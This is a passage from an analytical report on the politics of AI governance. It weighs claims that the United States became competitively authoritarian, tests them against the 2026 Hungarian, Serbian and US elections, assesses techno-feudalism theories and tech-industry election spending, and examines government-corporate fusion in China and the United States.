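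### The rebuttal in American Affairs

*Authoritarianism, Reform, or Capture?*, a June 2025 *American Affairs* article co-written by the political scientist Julian Waller, accepts the hybrid-regime framework but denies that it fits the United States. According to the article, rulers in hybrid regimes manage elections by taking control of electoral commissions and ballot counting, by rewriting the electoral system so that opposition votes don't become seats, for example through widespread gerrymandering, and by co-opting legislators, governors and mayors. Waller and his co-author saw no evidence of systematic use of state resources for electoral purposes in the United States. The party in power had outspent its challenger in 2024 and still lost. Most newspapers and broadcasters were investigating the government aggressively, and opposition politicians campaigned freely.

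They also object to the use of the concept. In their view, a country is a democracy if courts and states constrain the executive and nobody knows who will win the next election, and calling such a country authoritarian makes the word meaningless. They think "state capture" better describes the most novel feature of Trump's return, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), through which Elon Musk cut federal agencies while his companies held government contracts. In state capture, private interests bend public institutions to their own ends, which can happen inside a working democracy.

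Other scholars also reject the label. KIOS quotes the law professor Jonathan Turley, who thinks that Trump has legitimate complaints about bias in universities and the media, but that they do not justify some of his methods. Kurt Weyland, who studies authoritarianism at the University of Texas, thinks Trump met little resistance at first but now meets more.

Setting the two cases against the original four standards narrows the disagreement considerably:

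| Standard for a democracy | Evidence that the United States falls short | Evidence that it still qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Free and fair elections | National gerrymandering, frightened donors, friendly owners buying broadcasters | States run elections, courts block interference, the opposition wins |
| Nearly universal right to vote | Some new obstacles, such as fewer polling places on campuses | Neither side disputes it |
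| Broad protection of civil liberties | Investigations of critics, pressure on law firms, universities and the press | Mass protests, a critical press, independent judges |
| Elected officials really govern | None | Neither side disputes it |

Some of the rebuttal's factual claims are now out of date. Since June 2025, Republicans have redrawn House districts in several states outside the usual ten-year cycle, a tactic on the rebuttal's list of authoritarian methods. The Ellison family, allies of Trump, has gained control of CBS and then CNN. Federal agents killed two protesters in Minneapolis in January 2026. However, the federal government still does not count the ballots and has not co-opted the opposition's governors, the other two methods on the list.

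The conceptual objection is more durable. Levitsky and Way's standards don't specify how serious abuse must be to change a state's category, so "mild competitive authoritarianism" and "badly damaged democracy" can describe the same facts. The similar scores of the United States and Hungary may also have different causes. Orbán's allies owned more than 500 news outlets, and Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt themselves consider American courts more independent than those of any other competitive authoritarian regime. On the other hand, Way says that Hungary under Orbán had very few violations of civil liberties.

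### The elections of 2026 as a test

Three governments accused of giving themselves an unfair electoral advantage lost elections in 2026. In Hungary, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the April 12 election, ending Orbán's 16 years in power. Orbán conceded the same night, according to RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban* (2026). Observers for the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organization, judged the campaign unfair but the voting orderly, according to a Hungarian report by Thurzó (2026), in *Európa Tanács*.

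The tilted electoral rules ended up helping the challenger, because an advantage that a ruler builds for the largest party goes to his opponents once they become the largest party. According to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), an advocacy group's account of the first 100 days after the election, Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats with 55.3 percent of the vote, under rules that reward majorities.

Serbia voted on October 25, after almost two years of student-led protests that began when a station canopy collapsed and killed 16 people. East Journal's *SERBIA* (2026) reports that the student-backed list won 141 of 250 seats and President Aleksandar Vučić's list won 103, ending 14 years of dominance by his party. Vučić conceded at once. Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe reported unequal campaign opportunities, misuse of public resources and pressure on voters, according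 to Qazinform's *Serbia’s student movement defeats Vučić’s party*.

Democrats won both houses of the US Congress on November 3. Open Canada's *A Huge Vote Against Trump* (2026) expected them to finish with 259 of the 435 House seats and a Senate caucus of 56, after leading the national House vote by 56 to 43 percent. It calls the election free and fair and says Trump's attempts to interfere in how states ran it essentially failed. Trump accepted the result. Unlike Orbán and Vučić, he stayed in office, because the presidency was not on the ballot.

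The Democratic victory shows only that the tilt toward Republicans was smaller than the swing against Trump. Way estimated before the vote that Democrats would lose about ten seats to gerrymandering. A House majority is 218 seats, so losing ten changes who controls the chamber only if Democrats would otherwise have won between 218 and 227. They finished far above that range. In a close year, the same maps could have kept Republicans in power.

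The New Republic (2026) argues that fair maps would have given Democrats 270 or 280 seats, and notes that they won only 14 of Texas's 38 although most Texans voted for them. Nationally, though, they won about 60 percent of the seats with 56 percent of the vote, which is hard to reconcile with a system that keeps the opposition from turning votes into power.

### Whether a defeat refutes the label

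Scholars drew different conclusions from the midterm results. Brendan Nyhan of Dartmouth, who co-directs a survey of experts on American democracy, called the results a turning point and said "the system held" in an interview for *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt, 2026). He added that voters were mostly rejecting Trump's handling of the economy and the war in Iran, and much less his attacks on democracy.

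The day after the vote, the Stanford political scientist Michael McFaul (2026) wrote that American democracy "bent but did not break" and that the country remains a democracy. He credited the courts, the press, civil society and the decentralized administration of elections. Three of these closely match arenas that Levitsky and Way named in 2002. McFaul sees their survival as evidence of democracy, but Levitsky and Way include it in their definition of competitive authoritarianism.

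Levitsky agreed that the administration's efforts to gain an advantage had failed, and credited the lawyers and judges who stopped many of them. He expects Trump to keep trying, but with less success now that Democrats control Congress. The New Republic called it "nonsense" to suggest that scholars had exaggerated the danger. It argued that oppositions often win under competitive authoritarianism and that Trump has two more years in office.

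Levitsky and Way's 2025 essay said that Republicans could lose, and five days before the midterms Way said that a Democratic victory would not change his view. Their label can look impossible to refute because it applies whether the government wins or loses, but Way also described what would change his view. He said that a Democratic president elected in 2028 could quickly end competitive authoritarianism by no longer using the Justice Department against opponents.

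How much an opposition victory in the 2026 midterms should count against the competitive authoritarian label depends on how often rulers lose elections in such regimes. Suppose an observer in October 2026 thought the United States equally likely to be a democracy or competitive authoritarian. Suppose the opposition had a 90 percent chance of winning in a democracy, since the president's party usually loses ground in midterms. If the opposition would win half the time under competitive authoritarianism, its victory lowers the probability that the label fits from 50 to 36 percent. If it would win only one time in ten, the probability falls to 10 percent.

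Levitsky and Way's position seems to have shifted. In 2025 they wrote that incumbents in these regimes lose "once in a while". By November 2026, after Hungary and Serbia, The New Republic was citing Way for the view that oppositions win often. The defeat is strong evidence against the label if incumbents lose only once in a while, but weak evidence if they lose often. The American Affairs account also allows for a defeat. It says that oppositions in these regimes can win after a major government error or a disastrous crisis, and an unpopular war with high prices might count as one.

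The November midterms are good evidence that American elections are still free and at least fair enough for the opposition to win decisively. They provide little evidence about whether people can criticize the government without reprisal, which is the other half of the case that the United States is a hybrid regime. Kaufman (2025), in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, sets a lower minimum for democracy than Levitsky and Way do, requiring broad suffrage and relatively free elections that give the opposition a reasonable chance of replacing the government. By that standard the United States is still a democracy. By Levitsky and Way's standard it may have stopped being one in 2025, but the argument that it remains outside the democratic category has been weaker since the midterms.

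### What this means for plans with a two-year horizon

AI strategies like Anthropic's assume that a state's regime type will stay the same while they are carried out. But Levitsky and Way (2020), in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, described competitive authoritarianism as a category with relatively fluid membership. On their account, the United States entered it within a year of Trump's inauguration and began to move back 21 months after the inauguration. Anthropic wants a lead over China of about 21 months. A country could therefore start building such a lead as a liberal democracy, be competitive authoritarian when it has the lead, and be a weakened democracy when it loses it.

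Decline can also be much quicker than escape. Examples from Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt, and from this year, show how long elected rulers of this kind can last. Indira Gandhi's emergency in India ended in less than two years, but the Law and Justice party governed Poland for about eight, Vučić's party dominated Serbia for 14, Orbán held on for 16, and Malaysia's ruling coalition lasted more than half a century. These are only the cases that ended, so they make escape look easier than it is.

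The American political calendar is a problem for arguments that rely on a democratic lead by 2028. Congress changed hands, but the executive branch runs export controls, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and Trump's term lasts until January 2029. If Way is right that only a new president can end competitive authoritarianism, the United States would remain in that category throughout the period that Anthropic treats as decisive, although a hostile Congress would restrain the president more. The winner of the 2028 election would then inherit the lead.

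Losing an election also doesn't undo what a government has done. Kaufman found that few, if any, recovering countries regained their earlier quality of democracy. Way thinks DOGE's dismissal of about 12 percent of the civil service taught those who remained that they risk retribution if they act independently. He also thinks that even rehired officials would fear another purge four years later.

Hungary's new government has a two-thirds majority, an advantage that American Democrats lack. The majority lets it amend the constitution and replace Orbán's appointees, according to Keystone-SDA's *Magyar's party wins two-thirds majority* (2026). Even so, the historian Stefano Bottoni considers this transition harder than the one from communism, according to ECPS's *Today’s Democratic Transition in Hungary Is More Difficult and Challenging Than 1989–1990*. Magyar's government also inherited Orbán's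 law on police use of facial recognition.

Hungary also shows how hard it would be for a coalition like Amodei's to recheck its members. *Breaking the Spell* reports that the new government has moved fast to reshape the presidency, the Constitutional Court and the media. These changes may be the only way to undo Orbán's system, but an inspector who saw only the changes could mistake them for a new attempt to capture the state.

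## The case that technology owners hold the power: techno-feudalism

The dispute over hybrid regimes is about who controls governments, but theorists of techno-feudalism think much of the power has moved from governments to the owners of digital platforms. If so, regime type matters less than it seems, because citizens of both democracies and autocracies are subject to the power of owners they did not elect.

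### How a platform becomes a fief

The best-known version of this argument comes from the economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis (2023), in *Technofeudalism*. He claims that capitalism has already ended because rent has replaced profit as what drives the economy. Firms earn profit by making things and selling them in competition with others, while owners earn rent by charging for access to something that people need and cannot easily get elsewhere.

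The process starts with what Varoufakis calls cloud capital, a network of algorithms, data centers and cables that learns people's habits and shapes what they want. Users improve it for free, since every search and review adds to its data about them. As buyers come to trust its suggestions, sellers have to go where the buyers are, and the owner can charge them for access. Varoufakis (2025) writes in *Big Tech are the new Soviets* that Amazon's cut can reach 40 percent of the price. Manufacturers accept this because their products would otherwise never appear near the top of the search results.

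The owner also makes the rules. It can shut out a seller who contacts customers without paying it, and it can rewrite its terms knowing that users who leave will lose their contacts, photos and message histories. The Washington Post's *It's hard to read this book and deny its power* (2024) gives the example of people who worked through online platforms and lost their accounts when the platforms left Russia in 2022.

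A platform's owner can charge more when it is harder for sellers to leave. The highest fee a seller will accept is its profit on the platform before the fee, minus the profit it could make elsewhere. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 espresso machines on a platform for $100 each, and each costs $50 to make. It earns $50,000 before the fee. If it left, it would sell only 200 machines and earn $10,000, so it will accept a fee of up to $40,000, or 40 percent of its sales. Suppose a rival platform then opens where it could sell 900 machines at a 10 percent fee and earn $36,000. The first platform can now charge at most $14,000, or 14 percent. So competition can greatly reduce the rent even if the manufacturer still needs some platform.

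The French economist Cédric Durand, whose *Techno-féodalisme* came out in 2020, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks dominant firms now invest mainly to extend their control over others, and much less to produce more. The American political theorist Jodi Dean focuses more on politics. She expects public authority to break up among private lords, as it did in the Middle Ages, while cities draw wealth from neglected hinterlands. According to Penguin Random House's summary of her 2025 book, *Capital's Grave*, she sees service workers, from nurses to delivery drivers, as the class that could lead resistance.

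### What the owners of AI control

Durand distinguishes four kinds of rent, which Evgeny Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), summarizes before attacking the theory. Extended to AI, they look like this:

| Kind of rent | Where it comes from | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Patents, copyrights and trademarks | Closed models, and terms that forbid customers to train rival models on the outputs |
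| Natural monopoly | Running infrastructure that a whole supply chain needs | Advanced data centers and cloud services |
| Dynamic innovation | Data sets that nobody else has | Records of how millions of people use an assistant |
| Intangibles differential | Serving extra customers at almost no extra cost | Weak, because every answer uses computing time and electricity |

The theory fits AI companies' control over access much better than it fits their costs. Streaming a song once more costs almost nothing, but an AI company has to pay for the compute behind each answer, which makes it look more like a manufacturer than a landlord. However, a developer can refuse a customer, withdraw a model or change what it will answer, often in many countries at once, and people who rely on the model have no vote on the decision.

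Varoufakis points out that governments depend on the same companies to operate, because they have moved archives, health data and even military software onto computers rented from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. His examples include US immigration officers using Amazon's image-recognition tool Rekognition, and the Israeli military using cloud and AI services from Amazon and Google.

These cases show that governments need suppliers, but not that suppliers are in charge, since the immigration agency and the army chose what to do with the tools. Disputes between an owner and a government are a better test. After Anthropic sought limits on military use, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which suggests that Washington, at least, can retaliate forcefully.

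### The same owners on both sides of the Pacific?

Varoufakis applies the theory to the contest between the United States and China. He thinks the world is splitting into two "super cloud fiefs", one based on the dollar and one on the yuan. China's largest technology companies (he lists Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Ping An and JD.com) combine shopping, messaging, entertainment and payments, and work directly with government agencies, including on facial-recognition surveillance. He finds actual democracy "increasingly far-fetched" because a small group of owners holds so much power in both countries.

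Varoufakis also sees the US chip controls of October 2022 as a defense of Wall Street and Silicon Valley, with national security as the pretext. A Chinese manufacturer that sells aluminum to Americans depends on the US trade deficit and on American ports. TikTok, Chinese-owned when he wrote, could earn dollars from American advertisers without either, and Chinese payment systems gave foreigners a way around the dollar. That motive would explain why the controls targeted China and left other autocracies alone. But payment apps do not need the most advanced chips, so the choice of what to restrict fits a military or AI motive at least as well.

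Varoufakis's account of China also creates a problem for his claim about the two countries. He calls it a great irony that the Chinese Communist Party is the only political force able to keep the technology owners in check, and cites Xi Jinping's limits on Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder. If the party can do that, the owners do not rule China. Regime type would then matter a good deal, though in the opposite way from Anthropic's argument, since one-party rule would check private power. That check is a poor substitute for democratic control, because the party sets the limits to suit itself. Varoufakis calls the society totalitarian and doubts whether ordinary Chinese people will gain any power from Xi's campaign.

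Durand (2025), in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, concludes more consistently that China is on a different path because the party remains in control. He applies the techno-feudal diagnosis mainly to the United States, where he thinks the Trump administration is letting private companies colonize politics, and to countries that depend on foreign technology. His evidence includes Palantir's growing government contracts and the Army's appointment of executives from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI who kept their company jobs.

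Morozov thinks techno-feudalism is wrong even about the United States, because it leaves out the state's part in building Silicon Valley through military spending, surveillance and foreign policy. He notes that Eric Schmidt, who later led the NSCAI, went from running Google to leading a Pentagon advisory board. He concedes that American firms may have all but colonized weaker states in Europe and Latin America. This narrower claim is more plausible than Varoufakis's, because a government with no large technology companies of its own has few ways to discipline a foreign supplier.

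### Bremmer's technopolar world

Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, makes a related claim that doesn't rely on an economic comparison with feudalism. In "The Technopolar Moment", a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that the largest technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space. He began with the events of January 2021, when Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network popular with his supporters.

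Bremmer treats the companies as geopolitical actors alongside states. Some want open global markets, some align themselves with a government, and some have founders who hope to outgrow governments. Unlike Varoufakis, he does not claim that capitalism has ended or that users have become serfs. Evidence that AI companies earn ordinary profits would therefore weaken only Varoufakis's theory, while evidence that governments can force the companies to obey would weaken both.

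### Whether AI companies behave like landlords

Morozov's main objection is that landlords can get rich without doing anything, while technology companies do a great deal. He points out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its research and development spending from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed more than a million people.

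He thinks critics have also misunderstood what Google sells. Google produces a search service, much as Spotify produces a music service, but Spotify pays record labels for its main input while Google pays almost nothing for its own, the web pages that other people wrote. That helps explain why Alphabet earned $41 billion in 2020 while Spotify lost $810 million. On this view, Google is an ordinary capitalist company with an unusually cheap raw material. AI developers resemble Google in this respect, because they have often trained models on other people's writing without paying for it.

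In 2025 Morozov updated the argument to cover AI. According to Durand's summary, he cited plans by Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure that year, along with price wars over AI services. He compared cloud computing to industrial machinery, which one company sells and another uses to make things.

Durand replies that feudal lords also competed, and spent heavily on castles and wars. This is a fair point, since one can't tell from spending alone whether a company is trying to produce more or to trap its customers. He adds that private investment across the rich economies, after allowing for worn-out equipment, collapsed in 2008 and has not recovered, and that productivity growth has slowed since the mid-1990s. He takes this as a sign that payments to technology companies are draining everyone else. But the productivity slowdown began before Google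 existed, and Durand himself lists inequality, finance and government policy among the other influences.

The price wars are harder to explain with this theory. As in the espresso example, a laboratory can charge only for its advantage over the next-best model, plus the customer's cost of switching. That advantage does not last long, because Chinese models are about six or seven months behind and an American company offers one of them to its own subscribers. Competition also weakens private rule-making, because customers who dislike one developer's terms can often go to another.

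But competition among a few giants does not mean that newcomers can join. In 2022 Morozov argued that building a rival to Google would be expensive for a start-up but affordable for an investor like SoftBank, with its $100 billion Vision Fund. The four companies' plans for 2025 averaged $80 billion each, so the entire fund would have paid for little more than a year of one company's AI infrastructure. Owners of chips and data centers therefore have more lasting power than developers of models, and a company that has both, plus billions of existing users, may keep customers even when its models are not the best. Durand quotes a Google DeepMind executive who names this combination as an advantage.

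Overall, the evidence favors Morozov on the economics. Rent has not replaced profit in AI, although some companies probably collect a good deal of both. *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, a review of all three books in American Affairs, observes that people agree more easily on the symptoms of decline than on a name for it. Morozov notes that many historians define feudalism politically, as a society in which people live in fear of arbitrary private power. That definition does not depend on rent, so unelected owners could still hold power over citizens in a fully capitalist economy.

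### What technology money achieved in the 2026 elections

If technology owners dominate elected governments, they should usually get the politicians they want. The US midterms were a test of this because technology billionaires spent heavily on them. Elon Musk put in more than $445 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). That was nearly four times what the two main AI networks spent together.

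Leading the Future, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million to support light regulation. Public First, backed by Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million to support stricter rules. Both networks used super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The cryptocurrency industry also spent heavily.

| Contest | Technology money | Result |
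|---|---|---|
| Texas statewide races | About $224 million from Musk for Republicans | Democrats won nearly all of them |
| Ohio Senate | More than $64 million from the cryptocurrency industry against Sherrod Brown | Brown won |
| Nebraska Senate | $13.5 million from the cryptocurrency industry against Dan Osborn | Osborn lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4 million to $5 million from Leading the Future's network for Darline Graham | Graham lost, in a state Trump had won by 18 points |
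| New York's 12th House district, Democratic primary | $8 million from Leading the Future against Alex Bores, and $15 million to $19 million from the other side for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, whom neither side backed |
| Colorado's 8th House district | About $600,000 from Public First's network against the Republican incumbent | The Democrat, who had sponsored a state AI law, won |

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts the competitive races that AI and cryptocurrency groups entered. By the morning after the vote, twelve of those races had results, and the groups' side had lost nine. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the money on the losing side went to the Ohio race, where no AI company's money was at stake. Without that race, spending on the losing side falls below $11 million.

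Leading the Future had a better record, but the fact that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won is weak evidence of its influence, because many of them ran in safe seats. A group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each had a 40 percent chance would expect about 41 winners even if its money changed no votes.

Musk's spending may have narrowed the margins of these defeats, so they don't prove that money is useless. But Democrats won the national House vote by 13 points, and his spending clearly could not overcome a swing of that size. In the same election, two-thirds of voters told exit pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centers. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that Democrats in several states campaigned successfully on unease about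 data centers.

Spending can also work by frightening politicians. Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, the legislator behind New York's AI law, and colleagues considering similar bills will have noticed. The threat weakens when targets survive, as Brown did. Nor does financial support guarantee loyalty. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to the group after many OpenAI employees objected.

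Companies do not need a friendly majority to prevent regulation. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, more than Democrats will have, and Trump can veto whatever passes. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, cites the previous election cycle as a warning, when the cryptocurrency industry spent about $200 million and a major bill followed. According to The New Republic, Democrats had to ask anti-Trump billionaires for money, which may make the party less willing to challenge the wealthy.

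On balance, the elections count against the strong political claim that technology owners already rule. If they did, they would have little need to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on elections, and they would not lose so many of the races they cared about. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025) describes another interpretation of the billionaires' presence at Trump's inauguration, in which they came to pay tribute to a ruler who had tamed them. That interpretation fits the evidence at least as well as techno-feudalism does. The election results are still consistent with a weaker claim, that technology owners can delay laws most voters want.

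### What techno-feudalism predicts about AI governance

Techno-feudalism sorts states by who owns the technology they depend on. A techno-feudal theorist would expect Germany to have more in common with the United Arab Emirates than with the United States, because Germany and the Emirates both rent much of their computing from American companies and must accept those companies' terms. Defenders of the democracy-autocracy division would expect Germany to handle AI more like the United States. Varoufakis (2025), in *Technofeudalism is war's handmaiden*, blames Europe's slide into "relative irrelevance" on its lack of cloud capital.

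The theory also predicts that a change of government will matter much less than a change in a supplier's terms. On this view, a new parliament would struggle to regulate AI companies even with a clear mandate. Varoufakis gives two reasons. Price caps achieve little when services are free or already the cheapest available, and platforms are much harder to break up than an oil company with separate refineries and stations. Both reasons apply less well to AI. Companies sell much of it by subscription or by use, so regulators have prices to cap. Chips, data centers and models often belong to different companies already, and a regulator could try to keep them apart. Schneier notes in *Is AI Good for Democracy?* that various democracies are already using antitrust law, human rights protections and public alternatives to corporate AI to resist the companies' power.

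The new Congress will not provide a clean test of techno-feudalism. If it passes no AI law, the president's veto and the Senate's 60-vote rule could explain the failure even if technology owners had no power over it. A better test would be a country whose government has a working majority, wants to regulate AI, and depends on foreign suppliers. It would seriously weaken the theory if the suppliers complied and kept operating there, and support it if they withdrew their models and the government gave way.

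## The case that states and AI companies are fusing

Defenders of the democracy-autocracy division and theorists of techno-feudalism both treat governments and companies as separate parties, but disagree about which has more power over AI. Other writers think this separation is breaking down in the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. If both countries are moving toward corporate-state fusion, in which neither government nor large firms act independently, then how a country chooses its rulers is a poor guide to who decides how it builds and uses AI.

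"Fusion" could describe almost any contact between officials and businesses, so it helps to look for measurable signs. A government can own shares in AI companies, or buy so much from one that each depends on the other. People can move between jobs as officials and executives, or hold both at once. Companies can also take over work the state normally does, such as finding suspects or enforcing court rulings. A country can score high on one of these signs and low on another.

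### China's party-state capitalism

The political scientists Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue in *Party-state capitalism in China* that the usual label for the Chinese economy, "state capitalism", is out of date. Under state capitalism, a government owns big firms and steers markets to develop the country. Under party-state capitalism, the Communist Party's political survival comes before development, and the party uses its power to discipline private firms. It expects both entrepreneurs and foreign companies in China to follow the party line.

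The Chinese Communist Party can influence a company by owning as little as 1 percent of it, through what the government calls special management shares. In 2016 the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, bought 1 percent of a Beijing internet company and installed a director who could veto content. In 2021 a state fund bought 1 percent stakes in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter. It got a board seat at each, which an ordinary investor with 1 percent could not expect.

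China's government spends heavily on its chip industry. The first stage of its national semiconductor fund, set up in 2014, allocated $21 billion, and local governments' contributions brought the total to $77 billion. A second stage in 2019 added $30.5 billion. An OECD study found that most of the chip firms receiving state support did not meet China's own definition of a state-owned enterprise, so counting only state-owned firms would miss much of the government's role.

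Party members also organize inside companies. According to the party, 1.88 million private and other non-state firms, more than 73 percent of the total, had party cells by the end of 2017. Researchers find it hard to tell how often these cells change what a company does.

Military-civil fusion extends the same approach to defense. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 to get the army, private firms and universities to share technology, people and facilities. American officials cite it to justify chip controls, since a chip sold to a civilian company might end up serving the army. But fusion is a goal, and Beijing would not need a national campaign to achieve it if few barriers separated the army from companies.

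Private companies also do much of the state's work. Private entrepreneurs founded Hikvision and Dahua, China's largest makers of video surveillance equipment, which sell mostly to public bodies. Alipay, the payment app that grew out of Alibaba, has helped enforce court rulings by lowering debtors' credit scores or suspending their accounts. During the pandemic, health codes in Alipay and WeChat controlled entry to shops, offices and trains.

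Still, the interests of the party and the companies have not merged. In November 2020 Beijing abruptly blocked a $39 billion share sale by Alipay's owner, Ant Group, and forced the company to restructure. China is therefore a clear case of companies losing their independence to a party that has kept its own. "Command" may describe the relationship better than "fusion", at least for large firms in sensitive industries. Small private businesses have more freedom.

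### What Washington now owns

Until recently the American government seldom owned shares in companies outside wars and financial crises. Under the second Trump administration it has bought into dozens, mostly in chips, critical minerals and energy:

| Company | Year | What the government got |
|---|---|---|
| MP Materials (rare earths) | 2025 | $400 million in preferred stock and a warrant, worth about 15 percent if converted and exercised |
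| Intel (chips) | 2025 | A 9.9 percent stake in exchange for $8.9 billion |
| U.S. Steel | 2025 | A "golden share" with a veto over some company decisions |
| Trilogy Metals (minerals) | 2025 | 10 percent for $35.6 million |
| Lithium Americas | 2025 | Warrants for 5 percent, in exchange for deferring loan payments |
| GlobalFoundries (chips) | 2026 | About 2 percent |

The US government has been acquiring stakes in companies quickly. In February 2026 CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* put the money committed at $10 billion, most of it for Intel. By the middle of the year CFR's *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* had counted $26.7 billion across thirty deals, though the two think tanks may count differently. One addition, according to the Cato Institute (2026), was a plan to give nine quantum-computing companies about $2 billion for minority stakes, with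 half of the money going to IBM. By December the government held stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

Intel's case shows how ownership changes the government's incentives. Washington converted $8.9 billion in promised but unpaid grants into 433.3 million Intel shares, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. The stake made the government Intel's largest shareholder and was worth $36 billion by April 2026, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* (2026). Each $1 rise in Intel's share price adds about $433 million to the value of the government's stake, and the government also regulates Intel and its competitors. The administration also dropped the clawback and profit-sharing terms on an earlier $2.2 billion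 grant, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026).

As in China, the size of a government's stake in a company is a poor measure of its control. The Intel stake is passive, which limits the government's formal say in the company. The golden share in U.S. Steel is closer to Beijing's special management shares. Lincicome (2026) notes in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that the administration has already used it to stop the company from shutting down production at an aging plant in Illinois.

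Washington's most striking intervention was in Nvidia, a company in which it owns no stake. Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive on November 12, 2026 after admitting an affair with a Chinese technology executive who US officials allege was an intelligence asset. The board rejected his offer to return, then reinstated him on November 23. President Trump took credit, saying "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Action News Jax, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

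Influence seems to have run in both directions. Nvidia announced that senior officials had given it confidence that Huang's return posed no risk to national security, although federal authorities were still investigating (Mollman, 2026, *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*). Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments and denies a conflict of interest. This is probably the best American example of fusion in the strict sense, because neither the directors choosing a chief executive nor the officials judging the security risk appear to have acted independently.

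The US government holds no stake in any leading AI model developer, but politicians and executives have raised the idea. OpenAI was reported in July to have discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. Abdullahi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that this would raise questions about regulatory conflicts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that rivals put similar stakes into a public fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take half of the largest AI companies, partly to block "oligarch decisions", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026). He and Trump have opposite aims, which is a reason not to treat public ownership as evidence of authoritarian intent.

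### Contracts, staff and public functions

The largest defense AI contracts limit what the military can spend but don't commit it to spending that much. On July 31, 2025, the U.S. Army signed an agreement of up to ten years, with a ceiling of $10 billion, with Palantir, a data-analysis company co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel. In March 2026 it signed one with the drone maker Anduril, with a ceiling of $20 billion. The Army calls Palantir's ceiling a maximum potential value, and Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026) quotes Anduril's president as saying that the company's deal had "no money attached to it". Two large orders in August and September 2026 gave Palantir $175 million, less than 2 percent of its ceiling.

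Revenue is a better measure of dependence. Palantir earned $809 million from US government customers between April and June 2026, 90 percent more than a year earlier. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Palantir therefore earned more from the government in three months than all four companies together could earn under those agreements. The financial case for fusion is strong for a few defense-technology companies but weak for the companies building the most capable models.

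A Pentagon memo from August 2026 is better evidence of favoritism than the ceilings are. In it, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told agencies to find uses for Palantir's software and set aside up to $243.9 million without competition. Buyers normally decide what they need before choosing a seller. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, notes that Feinberg did not address the justifications the law requires for skipping competition. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026) reports that the products were not disclosed.

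Yet the Pentagon does not always do what Palantir wants. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in May the company filed a protest against the Defense Intelligence Agency for refusing to consider a commercial product for its data systems. Anduril could not start work under its production contract for a robotic fighter jet until Congress provided the money.

The exchange of staff is harder to measure. The Army officers commissioned from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI belong to the unit Detachment 201, and other former employees of Palantir and Anduril hold posts across the Army and in the White House science office. Feinberg co-founded the investment firm Cerberus, and a former Cerberus executive now runs the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital. The office can lend up to $200 billion, and Cerberus invests in some of the same industries.

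The clearest example of delegation is immigration enforcement, where officers still make the arrests but Palantir does some of the investigative work. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) awarded the company $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, which is meant to show migrants' movements in near real time and help officers choose whom to arrest. Leaked messages show Palantir engineers working in sprints to help locate people ICE wanted to deport.

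### Advocates and critics

In their 2025 book *The Technological Republic*, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue for closer ties between the government and software companies. They think Silicon Valley grew out of national projects in which the government and scientists worked together, then turned away from such projects and spent its talent on consumer products. They want software companies to commit to national problems, above all the AI arms race, and the government to adopt the engineering habits that made those companies successful. In spring 2026 they condensed the book into a 22-point manifesto.

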